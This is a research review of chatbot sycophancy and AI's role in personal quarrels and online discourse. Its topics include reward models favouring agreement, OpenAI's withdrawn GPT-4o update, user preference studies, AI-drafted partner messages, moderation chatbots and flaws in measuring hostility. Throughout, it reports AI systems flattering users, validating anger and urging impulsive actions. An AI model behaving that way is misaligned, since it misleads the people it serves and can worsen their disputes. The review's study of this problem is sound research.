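Suppose every answer telling Joel he is right scores one point higher than every answer telling him he isn't. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. If the starting model agrees with him 30% of the time, a β of 1 raises that to 54% and a β of 2 raises it to 76%. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same values of β raise that to about 3% and 7%.

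Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies to each question that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. On the other questions, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer.

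These reward models scored truthful answers above answers that agreed with the user more often than the reverse, so training on their scores doesn't always push a model toward agreement. But one model was more sycophantic overall after this kind of training than before it.

Raters can check a factual answer against a known one, but few could check whether Joel owes Marta an apology, so they would have only their own impression to judge a pleasant reply by. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people favour answers that match what they already believe. The thumbs-up button works this way, with Joel rating a reply about his own conduct. Even readers with no stake in a dispute miss many of the endorsements in a chatbot's replies.

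One remedy that follows from the formula is to subtract points when the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, subtracting one point from every agreeing answer would leave the model exactly as agreeable as it was before training. To apply this penalty, developers need to know which beliefs are false. For a quarrel, they would usually have to use a cruder penalty, such as subtracting points when the model hears each person's side separately and tells both that they were not at fault.

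### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A public example of part of this loop began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations.

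In its second explanation, OpenAI said the update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying this signal was often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But the update's changes also weakened the influence of the main reward signal. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

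The company's checks before release missed the same problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the episode, reports that OpenAI had told its testers to look at tone and style but had not specifically asked about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off". The company decided to launch it because users rated it well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions.

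This is the clearest real case in which training on user approval was followed by a more agreeable model, but the evidence is the company's own explanation of its mistake. The update contained several changes, and outsiders can't repeat the training with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings left out to see whether the sycophancy disappears. No one measured whether the model's users quarreled more during those days.

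The case also shows that user complaints can lead a company to stop the loop. The company reversed the change before ratings of the more sycophantic model's replies could do much to shape a successor. Although users rated individual replies well, the model as a whole got a bad reputation within days.

Agreement also doesn't automatically build up from one model to the next. If each new model started from the last one and went through the same training, the odds of agreement would multiply every time. In the example with a β of 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 54%, then to 76% and 90%. But OpenAI describes starting its training from a base model. If every update does this, the push toward agreement starts over each time, and it could build up only through something that carries over, such as users who come to expect more agreement and rate accordingly, or training examples written by an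 earlier, more agreeable model.

### How much agreement do people want?

Companies that follow user ratings when training chatbots will keep making them more agreeable as long as people prefer the more agreeable of two chatbots. If people want agreement only up to a point, the increase should level off.

Some results point to strong demand for sycophantic chatbots. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the one that disapproved of them. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they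 were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The 228 people Ibrahim and colleagues asked about support said that understanding and validation mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI. People apparently don't go to a chatbot for understanding and validation, but they like getting them.

An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann seems to contradict this. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again, knowing that their answer might determine a later chat. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points on a 5-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. By contrast, they were about 5 percentage points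 more likely to want a newer model again than an older one.

These differences are tiny. More importantly, extra agreement did not increase demand for the chatbot. Naveed and Fain found similar results with 200 people who discussed topics such as a four-day working week. Participants rated a chatbot instructed to be objective lower than the default one, by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Two chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic scored no higher than the default.

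The findings are consistent if more agreement makes a chatbot more popular only up to about the level that ordinary chatbots already provide. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice below that level, because they had removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies and none of the three options was an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann, and in effect Naveed and Fain, offered a choice between the ordinary level and a higher one. If so, ratings would quickly push a blunt chatbot toward flattery but would do little to make an already flattering one more so.

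It would also mean a less sycophantic chatbot has a commercial problem, though perhaps a smaller one than these ratings imply. Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot may have lost points as much for how it disagreed as for disagreeing, and their experiment couldn't separate the two. Isley and colleagues found that gentler wording makes criticism more welcome without changing the verdict.

So far, sycophancy looks roughly stable across the market, with little sign that competition is driving it up. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their 30 decision tasks to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest few were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points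 a year. None was as sycophantic as the version the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic.

That is good evidence against runaway growth in sycophancy through model updates. But it covers advice on things like saving, betting and sharing money, and it comes mostly from models accessed through programming interfaces. Some apps are considerably more sycophantic than the interfaces to the same models. A flat trend also means that sycophancy has not declined. Companies may be holding it steady because they learned from the GPT-4o episode, or because users don't reward them for going further.

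Demand may also differ in a quarrel. In the decision tasks, people were most eager to consult the chatbot on problems that were complex or had a correct answer, and less eager on moral ones. Someone working out a tax bill has a reason to want the truth rather than flattery. Joel, ashamed about the money, may want to hear that he is a good friend. The three-way choice in which people picked agreement most often was about personal situations like his.

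## What happens when AI writes or mediates messages between people

So far, only Joel has read his chatbot's replies. If he pastes sentences from them into a text to Marta, those sentences become part of the quarrel, and she may ask her own chatbot how to answer.

AI can draft a private message for one side of a dispute, as when Joel asks for an apology that doesn't admit too much, or help someone write a public comment that strangers then read and answer. It can also act as a go-between. A messaging app might hold back Joel's angriest text and suggest a softer version, or a forum's moderators might send a chatbot to talk to someone who called Marta a liar. Drafting tools usually serve the person typing, whereas researchers have mostly designed go-betweens to calm people down.

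### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for ChatGPT's effect in r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They compared comments from the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with comments from the three months after. To allow for seasonal changes, they made the same comparison for the previous year and subtracted that result from the first. The data cover 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people.

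To measure political slant, the researchers identified which phrases each party used more in 2021 speeches in the US Congress. Democrats said "gun violence" more often, for example, and Republicans said "gas prices". They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on the phrases in it, then sorted commenters into liberal-leaning, neutral and conservative-leaning groups by their average score between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

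After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 toward the liberal end compared with the year before, and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 toward the conservative end. The shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues describe it as enough to push a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but at least half of all comments score zero or very close to it, so even a tiny change moves a comment past many others.

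Comments also became slightly more civil. Hostility, measured by how close a comment's words were in meaning to "hate", fell by 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations in both groups. Toxicity, scored by a classifier, fell by less than 0.01 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant. Expressions of anger hardly changed.

To explain the shift in slant, the researchers compared each reply with its author's average just before ChatGPT's release. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved further toward the side of the post they answered than other replies did. This strengthened the shared slant between allies more than it softened disagreement between opponents. Wang and colleagues see this as a form of sycophancy, in which the model's reply leans toward the post it is answering. If they are right, a friend of Marta's who uses a chatbot to comment on her post will probably get warm agreement,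 while a friend of Joel's who does the same may get something milder than he would have written himself.

### Did the two sides really move apart?

Adding up the published coefficients shows how much each group's slant changed around November 30 in each winter. Positive numbers are shifts toward the conservative end. The first row comes from a check in which the researchers moved the assumed release date back a year.

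| Winter | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| 2021–22 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT released) | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

Neither group moved much when ChatGPT arrived. Almost all of the estimated effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved toward the middle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier seasonal pattern, not an absolute divergence.

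The way they sorted authors could explain why that winter was unusual. Suppose someone writes about gas prices twice in the autumn of 2021. She counts as conservative-leaning, partly by chance, and her score falls back toward zero when she moves on to other subjects in December, an effect called regression to the mean. Her score is already lower by the autumn of 2022, so it doesn't drop in the same way the next winter. Subtracting one winter's change from the other's would then make the two sides appear to move apart in 2022 even if ChatGPT had changed nothing.

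Other results fit this explanation. The apparent effect was nearly four times as large among less active authors, whose averages depend more on chance because they come from fewer comments. It was also concentrated among authors with the most extreme starting scores. The researchers' test with a false release date of May 30 showed that comments in the comparison year became more partisan at the end of May 2021, just as the sorting period began. The sorting would also produce the results of the false-date checks, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence against an earlier trend. It probably accounts for much, and perhaps all, of the reported divergence. Sorting authors by comments from before both comparison years would be a simple way to check.

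The slant score is also a poor measure of what people think. For example, someone who calls voter ID laws racist has still used a phrase that counts as Republican. The researchers compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers of political leaning, and the strongest correlation was only about 0.03.

### Could the researchers tell which comments used AI?

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in a comment's length, its passive verbs and how predictable its wording was. They also used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for text from GPT-2, a much earlier model. The detector estimates the probability that a human wrote a text, and the researchers labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores "LLM-assisted".

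On average, the detector gave comments only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although three of the four periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. The paper's example of an AI-assisted comment is genuine, because the commenter introduced it as ChatGPT's view of what Republicans should be thinking. The detector gave that comment a 13% chance, compared with a median of 16.5% for all comments, so it was probably outside the lowest 30% and would have counted as human-written.

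The evidence that less active authors used AI more has the same weakness as the slant result. After ChatGPT's release, the detector rated their comments as slightly more human than before. They look more AI-assisted only compared with the previous winter, when their human ratings rose by more.

These problems also weaken the finding that AI-assisted replies echo the post they answer. Comments with low scores tend to be longer, which leaves more room to repeat phrases from the post. The researchers could have checked whether similar comments echoed posts just as much in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but they report this analysis only for the months after it.

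The evidence for the drop in hostility is stronger, because it happened in the winter of ChatGPT's release and hostility barely changed the winter before. The cause is unclear, because hostility fell most among the most active authors, who showed the least sign of using AI, and it also fell in comments classed as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms. Alternatively, people may have calmed down after the November 2022 midterm elections, since most of the "before" period fell during the campaign. The false-date checks covered only slant, so they can't rule this out.

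The study doesn't show that affective polarization fell, because civil wording is only a rough sign of how people feel about the other side. It also covers only one forum in the first three months after ChatGPT's release, when people were just starting to use it.

### Messages drafted for a partner

Some of the best descriptions of AI in private disputes come from people who have posted about it. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) covers 131 public items from 2023 to 2026, including Reddit posts, videos and articles. In 62 of them, people described using AI to communicate with a partner, and in 26, people described a partner using it to communicate with them.

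Users most often described the AI as a kind of translator. One user was sorry but couldn't find a way to say so without sounding defensive. Others asked whether a draft was too harsh, or what a partner's ambiguous text meant. One woman uploaded the whole chat history of her relationship and received the answer that her boyfriend was the better communicator.

Many of the people who received AI-written messages felt deceived. A wife discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and every apology he had made over several months. Another person had opened up to a partner and later learned that AI had written the replies. In these accounts, people objected more to the secrecy and lack of effort than to the content of the messages. The discovery also changed how they saw earlier messages.

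This is a particular problem for apologies, because people often take the effort of writing one as a sign of regret. If Joel sends Marta a graceful apology and she later learns that a chatbot wrote it, she may doubt that he was ever sorry. Telling her at the start that he used a chatbot may not solve the problem. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which greater AI involvement made intimate messages seem less authentic, and a brief disclosure only partly made up for this.

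A few recipients reacted well, though far more complained. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to some difficult conversations, and she eventually took it as a sign that he cared. However, Wang and Luppi used search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they say their collection probably contains too many cases of secret or disputed use. People who never found out, or didn't mind, would have had little reason to post.

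### Using AI to understand the other person

People can also ask a chatbot how to handle a dispute and then write the message themselves. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had done this, most of them Chinese. In close relationships, the participants generally preferred advice to ready-made wording, which they found artificial.

Some people came to see the other person more kindly. One woman had lost all her money in a scam, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. A chatbot suggested that they were probably worried about her. She later explained her feelings to them. They were understanding, and she has since told them more about her life. A blind man whose parents had kept him from his grandfather's funeral believed they saw him as a burden. The chatbot suggested that they feared for his safety in a crowd and thought the grief would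 overwhelm him. He became more willing to talk to them and said it brought him closer to his family.

In both cases, the chatbot was guessing at the motives of people it had never heard from, just as Joel's would be if it told him that Marta wanted attention. A generous guess can be wrong too, and it could lead someone to excuse real mistreatment. But it can also prompt people to talk to each other, which gives them a chance to find out whether it was right, while a hostile guess is more likely to end the conversation.

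About half of participants thought AI had little or no effect on their relationships. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they felt they had learned to handle such situations themselves. Many valued it as a neutral voice, unlike friends who always took their side. That impression isn't strong evidence that the AI was neutral, because people in experiments have also called sycophantic chatbots objective.

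Wan and Hwang did not interview the parents and partners, who might have told these stories differently. Neither the interviews nor the public accounts of AI-drafted messages can show how often such things happen or whether AI caused them. For example, someone who asks a chatbot why her parents reacted badly may already want to make peace with them.

### Chatbots that talk to people who posted toxic comments

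Moderators usually deal with abuse by deleting comments or banning people. They rarely try to talk someone out of it, because those conversations are exhausting. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could have those conversations instead. With the permission of seven large Reddit communities, the researchers invited people to chat with one after moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had rated it toxic.

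About 12% of those invited agreed to take part without payment, for a total of 893 participants. Some were randomly assigned to a control group with no chatbot, and the rest had 553 conversations with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the comment and tried to show them why it was inappropriate, in some versions by telling stories or citing the community's rules. Many people became defensive or found it condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

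In the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual. It opened with a broader question, either about what makes an online conversation productive or about something the person had done online and wasn't proud of.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |

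The gentler approach seems to have worked better, but the invitation had changed too. People who agree to chat about how they interact on Reddit may already be more reflective than people who agree to discuss a deleted insult, so the chatbot's manner may explain only part of the difference.

Some participants admitted that they had been wrong, asked for advice or promised to do better. But over the next four weeks, none of the chatbots significantly affected how toxic people's comments were or whether moderators removed another of their comments. In the second wave, the chatbots also did not significantly affect whether Reddit suspended people's accounts. People who had reflected on their behaviour did not change measurably more than the others.

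Foote and colleagues suggest that the best conversations were with people who already seldom posted toxic comments, so they had little room to improve. The people with the most toxic histories were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Participants may also have said what they thought was expected of them, or meant what they said but failed to act on it. The typical conversation had only three messages from each side, and habits formed over years are hard to change in such a short exchange.

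### Arguing with a chatbot before talking to a person

A chatbot can also prepare someone for a disagreement. In the experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each first spent about five minutes with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that opposed everything they argued, agreed with all of it or gave points on both sides. They then discussed the question by text with someone who was secretly a member of the research team. This person followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually working toward a consensus.

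| Chatbot | Changed their stated position after the chat | Later exchanges in which they expressed agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% | 31% |
| Balanced | 31% | 39% |
| Agreeing | 33% | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the balanced one. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots was almost as large but not statistically significant, with only 27 people in each group. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change of position.

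After a chatbot had told people they were right, they agreed more often with the person who opposed them in the later discussion. This result is more surprising, since one might expect the chatbot's agreement to make people stubborn. Song and colleagues suggest that people copied the chatbot's agreeable manner. Those who had faced the opposing chatbot agreed less often, but they mostly gave more noncommittal answers and didn't express significantly more disagreement.

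The evidence for this carry-over is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated 502 exchanges as independent, although they came from 83 people and some people agree more than others. The scripted partner also eventually conceded, which a real opponent might not do. As the researchers point out, few people's identity depends on their view of economic growth, so the results may not apply to a quarrel like Joel's.

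People also trusted the opposing chatbot least. It was told to oppose the user, so it had to switch sides when the user did, and one participant found it unreliable for that reason. A chatbot preparing Joel for a talk with Marta would probably do better to present the case she is likely to make and stick to it.

### Help with wording for couples

Software that adjusts the tone of messages is older than ChatGPT. Wan and Hwang cite a 2021 study by Mieczkowski and colleagues in which such tools made people's messages more positive. Newer systems can also explain why a sentence might hurt and suggest another way to make the same point.

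In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a chat app for couples based on Nonviolent Communication, a method developed by the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg. It teaches people to describe what happened without judging it, say what they feel and need, and make a clear request. Before the app delivers a message, a language model checks it for accusations, commands and personal judgments. If it finds any, the app holds the message back and warns the sender, who can revise it or send it unchanged. Either partner can also ask for an analysis of what both seem to feel and need.

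If Joel typed "You've always been petty about money", the app would probably stop him and suggest that he instead say the post embarrassed him and ask to talk about repayment. He would have to write the new version himself, because the researchers chose not to include a button that would replace his words.

In the main test, 31 people discussed real disagreements with their partners for up to 16 minutes at a time, on topics chosen to be only moderately upsetting. Everyone tried the app with no help, with a bare reminder, with neutral suggestions and with more empathetic ones. They then rated the conversations from 1 to 7.

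| Version | Communication (median) | Reflection and empathy (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.00 | 5.17 |
| Bare reminder | 5.29 | 5.50 |
| Neutral suggestions | 5.71 | 5.83 |
| Empathetic suggestions | 5.71 | 6.00 |

Both kinds of suggestions significantly improved communication ratings compared with no help, but the bare reminder didn't. Only the empathetic suggestions significantly improved ratings for reflection and empathy. Many participants said the interruption gave them time to calm down, but judging by the ratings, a pause may not be enough without an idea of what to write instead.

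These are people's own ratings, and they knew which version they had just used. Chan and colleagues don't report a count of hostile messages, so it is unclear whether people wrote fewer of them. Their tests also treated partners' ratings as independent, although two people rating the same conversation will often agree.

Fourteen of the participants then used the app for real conflicts over four weeks. That was too few for statistical tests, and they were free to keep their most sensitive arguments off the app. In interviews, some said they preferred the neutral suggestions when they were very angry, because they had no patience for a long, warm message. The version that works best in a staged disagreement may therefore not suit a serious fight.

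### What separates the calming uses from the inflaming ones

No experiment has compared all these uses directly, but the cases suggest that it matters, among other things, whether the AI gives a verdict. Chan and colleagues kept their app from acting as a referee because earlier research suggested that a referee would lead couples to compete over who was right. Wang and Luppi cite a study in which partners consulted separate chatbots until one partner announced, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend". By contrast, they describe a couple who kept having the same argument about chores and asked ChatGPT, in voice mode, to translate what each was saying for the other. The woman found it helpful because neither of them "had to be the bad guy".

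In that case, both partners also knew about the AI and could correct it at once if it misrepresented what they meant. Marta can't do that when Joel asks a chatbot in private what her texts mean. She also can't tell which parts of his reply came from him. One man quoted by Wang and Luppi felt "ambushed" in arguments by the opinions his girlfriend had collected from ChatGPT, so knowing about the AI isn't enough if it helps only one partner.

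Timing may also help explain why the couples' app looks more promising than the Reddit chatbots, although the researchers measured success very differently. The app intervened before a message was sent, when changing one sentence could still prevent hurt feelings. The chatbots intervened after the insult and had to change how people behaved over the following month, which is much harder.

A calmer exchange doesn't always settle the dispute. Some of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems. For example, a chatbot could help Joel write Marta a gentle message that says how much he values their friendship but doesn't mention the $600.

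## How amplification is measured and where the measures fail

To measure amplification, researchers have to choose what to compare the system with, how to set up that comparison, and how to score the result. Each choice can change the size of the estimate, and some can change its sign.

### The choice of comparison

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. This makes it more likely that being challenged made people less certain. Without the neutral chatbot for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that agreement makes people more certain.

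The choice of comparison also mattered in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. Their more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap between people with opposite leanings when compared with an ordinary chatbot, but not when compared with no chat.

Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different decisions. A company considering a more agreeable version of its chatbot needs to compare it with the current version. Joel, deciding whether to open the app, needs to compare using it with what he would do otherwise, such as phoning his brother or lying awake. A group that does nothing is an imperfect substitute for those alternatives, because the people with a chatbot also spend several minutes thinking about their problem.

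Researchers who compare a chatbot with a human adviser have to choose which human to use. Cheng and colleagues chose their four imagined dilemmas because Reddit and GPT-4o disagreed about them, so those dilemmas can't show how often people and chatbots disagree.

The measured effect of a feed can also depend on which feed people start with. Gauthier and colleagues tested switching people between the same two feeds in both directions, and only turning the algorithm on changed their opinions.

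Measured amplification also depends on which factors researchers control for. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from Twitter users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranked feed than left-leaning ones, regardless of the reader's party. This advantage disappeared when the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether its owner, Elon Musk, had replied to or retweeted the account.

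This suggests that the ranking favoured agitating posts and accounts Musk had noticed, and that both were more common on the right. Readers still saw more of the right-leaning accounts, so the result doesn't show that the ranking treated the two sides equally in practice. The uncontrolled figure measures what people saw, and adding controls helps explain why they saw it. In a study of hostility, controlling for agitating posts could remove the effect the researchers want to measure.

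### What each design can identify

Researchers can program test accounts to follow certain users and like or ignore certain posts. Because they control everything these accounts do, they can see how a feed responds to a particular behaviour. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a refinement with two accounts. One behaves like a real user and the other follows the platform's recommendations at random, so the difference between them shows what the recommendations add to the user's own preferences. But a test account can't get angry or change its mind, and its programmed clicks may not resemble what people do.

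Researchers can use browser extensions to study real people's feeds without the platform's permission. The extensions can measure what people see and, if they also rearrange the feed, how people respond. But they can only work with posts that reach the browser. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the extra hostile ones from other participants' feeds. The sample is also limited to people willing to install tracking software, and the platform's own ranking model keeps running behind the extension.

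A platform can change the ranking for a very large number of people, on phones as well as computers, but outsiders then depend on the company to say what it changed. Bagchi and colleagues point out that academics registered the plan for the 2020 Facebook experiment in advance, while Meta had no duty to register the changes it made to the ranking. They add that a company that knew researchers were studying it could adjust its algorithm to look better, though they don't accuse Meta of having done so.

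Even a large trial may not explain a null result. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) quotes a joint statement by Stroud and Tucker, two leaders of the Meta project. They said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes, but that they didn't know why. The trial may have been too short, the platforms may have already influenced people over many years, or people may get information from too many other sources.

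Before-and-after studies cost less because researchers can use an event that has already happened, but other things change at the same time. Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of Meta's emergency changes this way. They note that false claims about the election may have surged in the same weeks, in which case the changes had a larger effect than they estimated. The study of Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release had a similar problem, because an election campaign had just ended.

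In a simulation, researchers can change everyone's feed at once and study the effects over any length of time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed. Engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly over the accounts users already follow, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour. The fall matches the direction of Gauthier and colleagues' results on X, but it depends partly on the simulation's rule that people with the chronological feed can see only accounts they have already retweeted. A simulation could also predict engagement correctly and still be wrong about opinions or feelings.

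### Observing a whole loop

Most experiments test one link in a feedback loop, such as the effect of a reply on the person who reads it. To estimate the loop gain, researchers need to follow a change from the user's message to the system's output and back to the user's next message.

For a chatbot, they could start with two experiments. In the first, they would send a model pairs of messages like Joel's, with one message in each pair a point more hostile on some scale, and measure how much more hostile the model's reply to that message was. In the second, they would randomly give people replies that differed in hostility and measure how hostile those people's next messages were. Suppose an extra point in the message adds 0.6 points to the reply, and an extra point in the reply adds 0.5 points to the next message. The gain is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the loop would eventually turn one extra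 point into about 1.4.

That calculation assumes that people and models respond the same way on the tenth turn as on the first. A better experiment would randomize one early reply, leave the rest of the conversation alone and record every message. The loop would be weak if the two groups sounded the same again five turns later, and its gain would be above 1 if the gap between them kept growing.

On a social network, even a test that gives some whole communities a new ranking and leaves others with the old one could mismeasure the effect if clicks from both groups train the same ranking model. Some of the new ranking's effect would then reach the control group, and the difference between the groups would not include it. A platform could avoid this by training a separate model for each group.

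### The amplification ratio and its errors

Researchers who count hostile posts can express the result as an amplification ratio, the share of posts that are hostile under the system divided by the share under the comparison. A ratio of 1 means no amplification. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, labels 12% of posts in chronological feeds and 18% of posts in ranked feeds as hostile. The ratio is 18/12, or 1.5.

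Classifiers make two kinds of mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of hostile posts that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of other posts that it correctly leaves alone. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity 95%, and the true share of hostile posts is θ, the classifier will flag a share

p = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives θ = (p − 0.05) / 0.75, or in general

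θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) for studies that use language models to score text. In the example, the correction gives true shares of about 9.3% and 17.3%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 posts from each feed.

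| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 93 | 173 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 75 | 139 |
| Other posts flagged by mistake | 45 | 41 |
| All flagged posts | 120 | 180 |

The true ratio is almost 1.9. Mistaken flags add a similar number of posts to both feeds, which pulls the measured ratio toward 1. Missed posts wouldn't change the ratio on their own if the classifier missed the same proportion in both feeds.

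The correction depends on accurate error rates. If specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the true shares would be 2.9% and 11.4%, and the ratio would be 4. Researchers estimate these rates by having people label some of the same posts, and they need many labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and flags 30% of cases, researchers need about 200 labelled cases to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. The two true shares in the earlier example are only eight points apart.

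The classifier's error rates may also differ between feeds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse one correction for several systems only if they assume the judge behaves the same way with all of them. Suppose ranked feeds contain more sarcasm and heated but civil argument, so specificity falls to 88% there but stays at 95% in the chronological feed. With the same counts of flagged posts, the true share in the ranked feed is then 8.8% and the ratio is 0.95, which makes the ranked feed slightly less hostile than the chronological one.

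Mistaken flags matter most when hostile content is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which violating content makes up 0.1% of the total. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are false. In the trials on Nextdoor, offensive posts were even rarer than the 0.1% in this example.

Even with a perfect classifier, researchers must choose whether to measure the share of posts that are hostile or the number a person sees each day. If someone reads 50 posts a day in a chronological feed and 80 in a ranked one, the true shares above mean she sees about 5 hostile posts a day in the first and 14 in the second. The ratio of daily counts is about 3, which is higher than the ratio of shares because the ranked feed also keeps her reading longer.

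Measuring tools can also be discontinued. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for this widely used toxicity classifier. After that, researchers can't use it to score new posts and check whether older results still hold.

### Language models as judges

Many studies of chatbots use a second language model to score the replies. These judges can miss most of the faults they are meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge used to check long conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions. It detected only about a fifth of the kinds of faults present, and in one set of conversations it reported none. A rate of zero from such a judge is therefore almost no evidence that faults are rare. Judges can also overcount. GPT-4o marked chatbots as accepting the user's framing of a dispute in far more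 cases than human raters did.

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with their research assistants' ratings. Such a correlation is good support for a claim that one chatbot is more sycophantic than another, but weaker support for a claim about how often a chatbot is sycophantic, because a judge that scored every response 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly with people.

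Reader ratings are another option. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in three studies with 877 people, who each read one conversation between a person and a chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept eight, which readers rate from 1 to 5. Three are about uncritical agreement, such as whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint or questioned their assumptions. Three are about obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, and two are about excitement.

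The researchers tested the scale on two chatbots, one instructed to agree with and flatter the user and the other to challenge the user. In one study, readers gave the flattering chatbot an average score of 4.09 and the challenging one 2.70, a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations. In the next, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. Three language models then rated 838 conversations, and their scores for the two chatbots differed by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations.

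The larger figures don't show that the models were better judges than people. Human readers differ from one another, which increases the spread of their ratings, so the same gap is smaller when measured in standard deviations. The two chatbots were also near opposite extremes, which made them easier to tell apart than two ordinary chatbots that differ a little.

The scale is practical because it doesn't require anyone to decide who is right in a quarrel, but for the same reason the score can't distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement. If Marta really wrote "pay me when you can", a chatbot that confirms she set no deadline still gets points for supporting Joel's viewpoint. A chatbot could also score high on excitement while telling Joel to pay her today.

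The three parts also relate differently to what people think of the chatbot. Readers trusted chatbots less if they seemed obsequious and more if they seemed excited. Sycophancy as a whole correlated only moderately with perceived empathy (0.32 and 0.24). Two chatbots with the same total score could therefore make quite different impressions, so it is worth reporting the three parts separately.

### Feelings, intentions and behaviour

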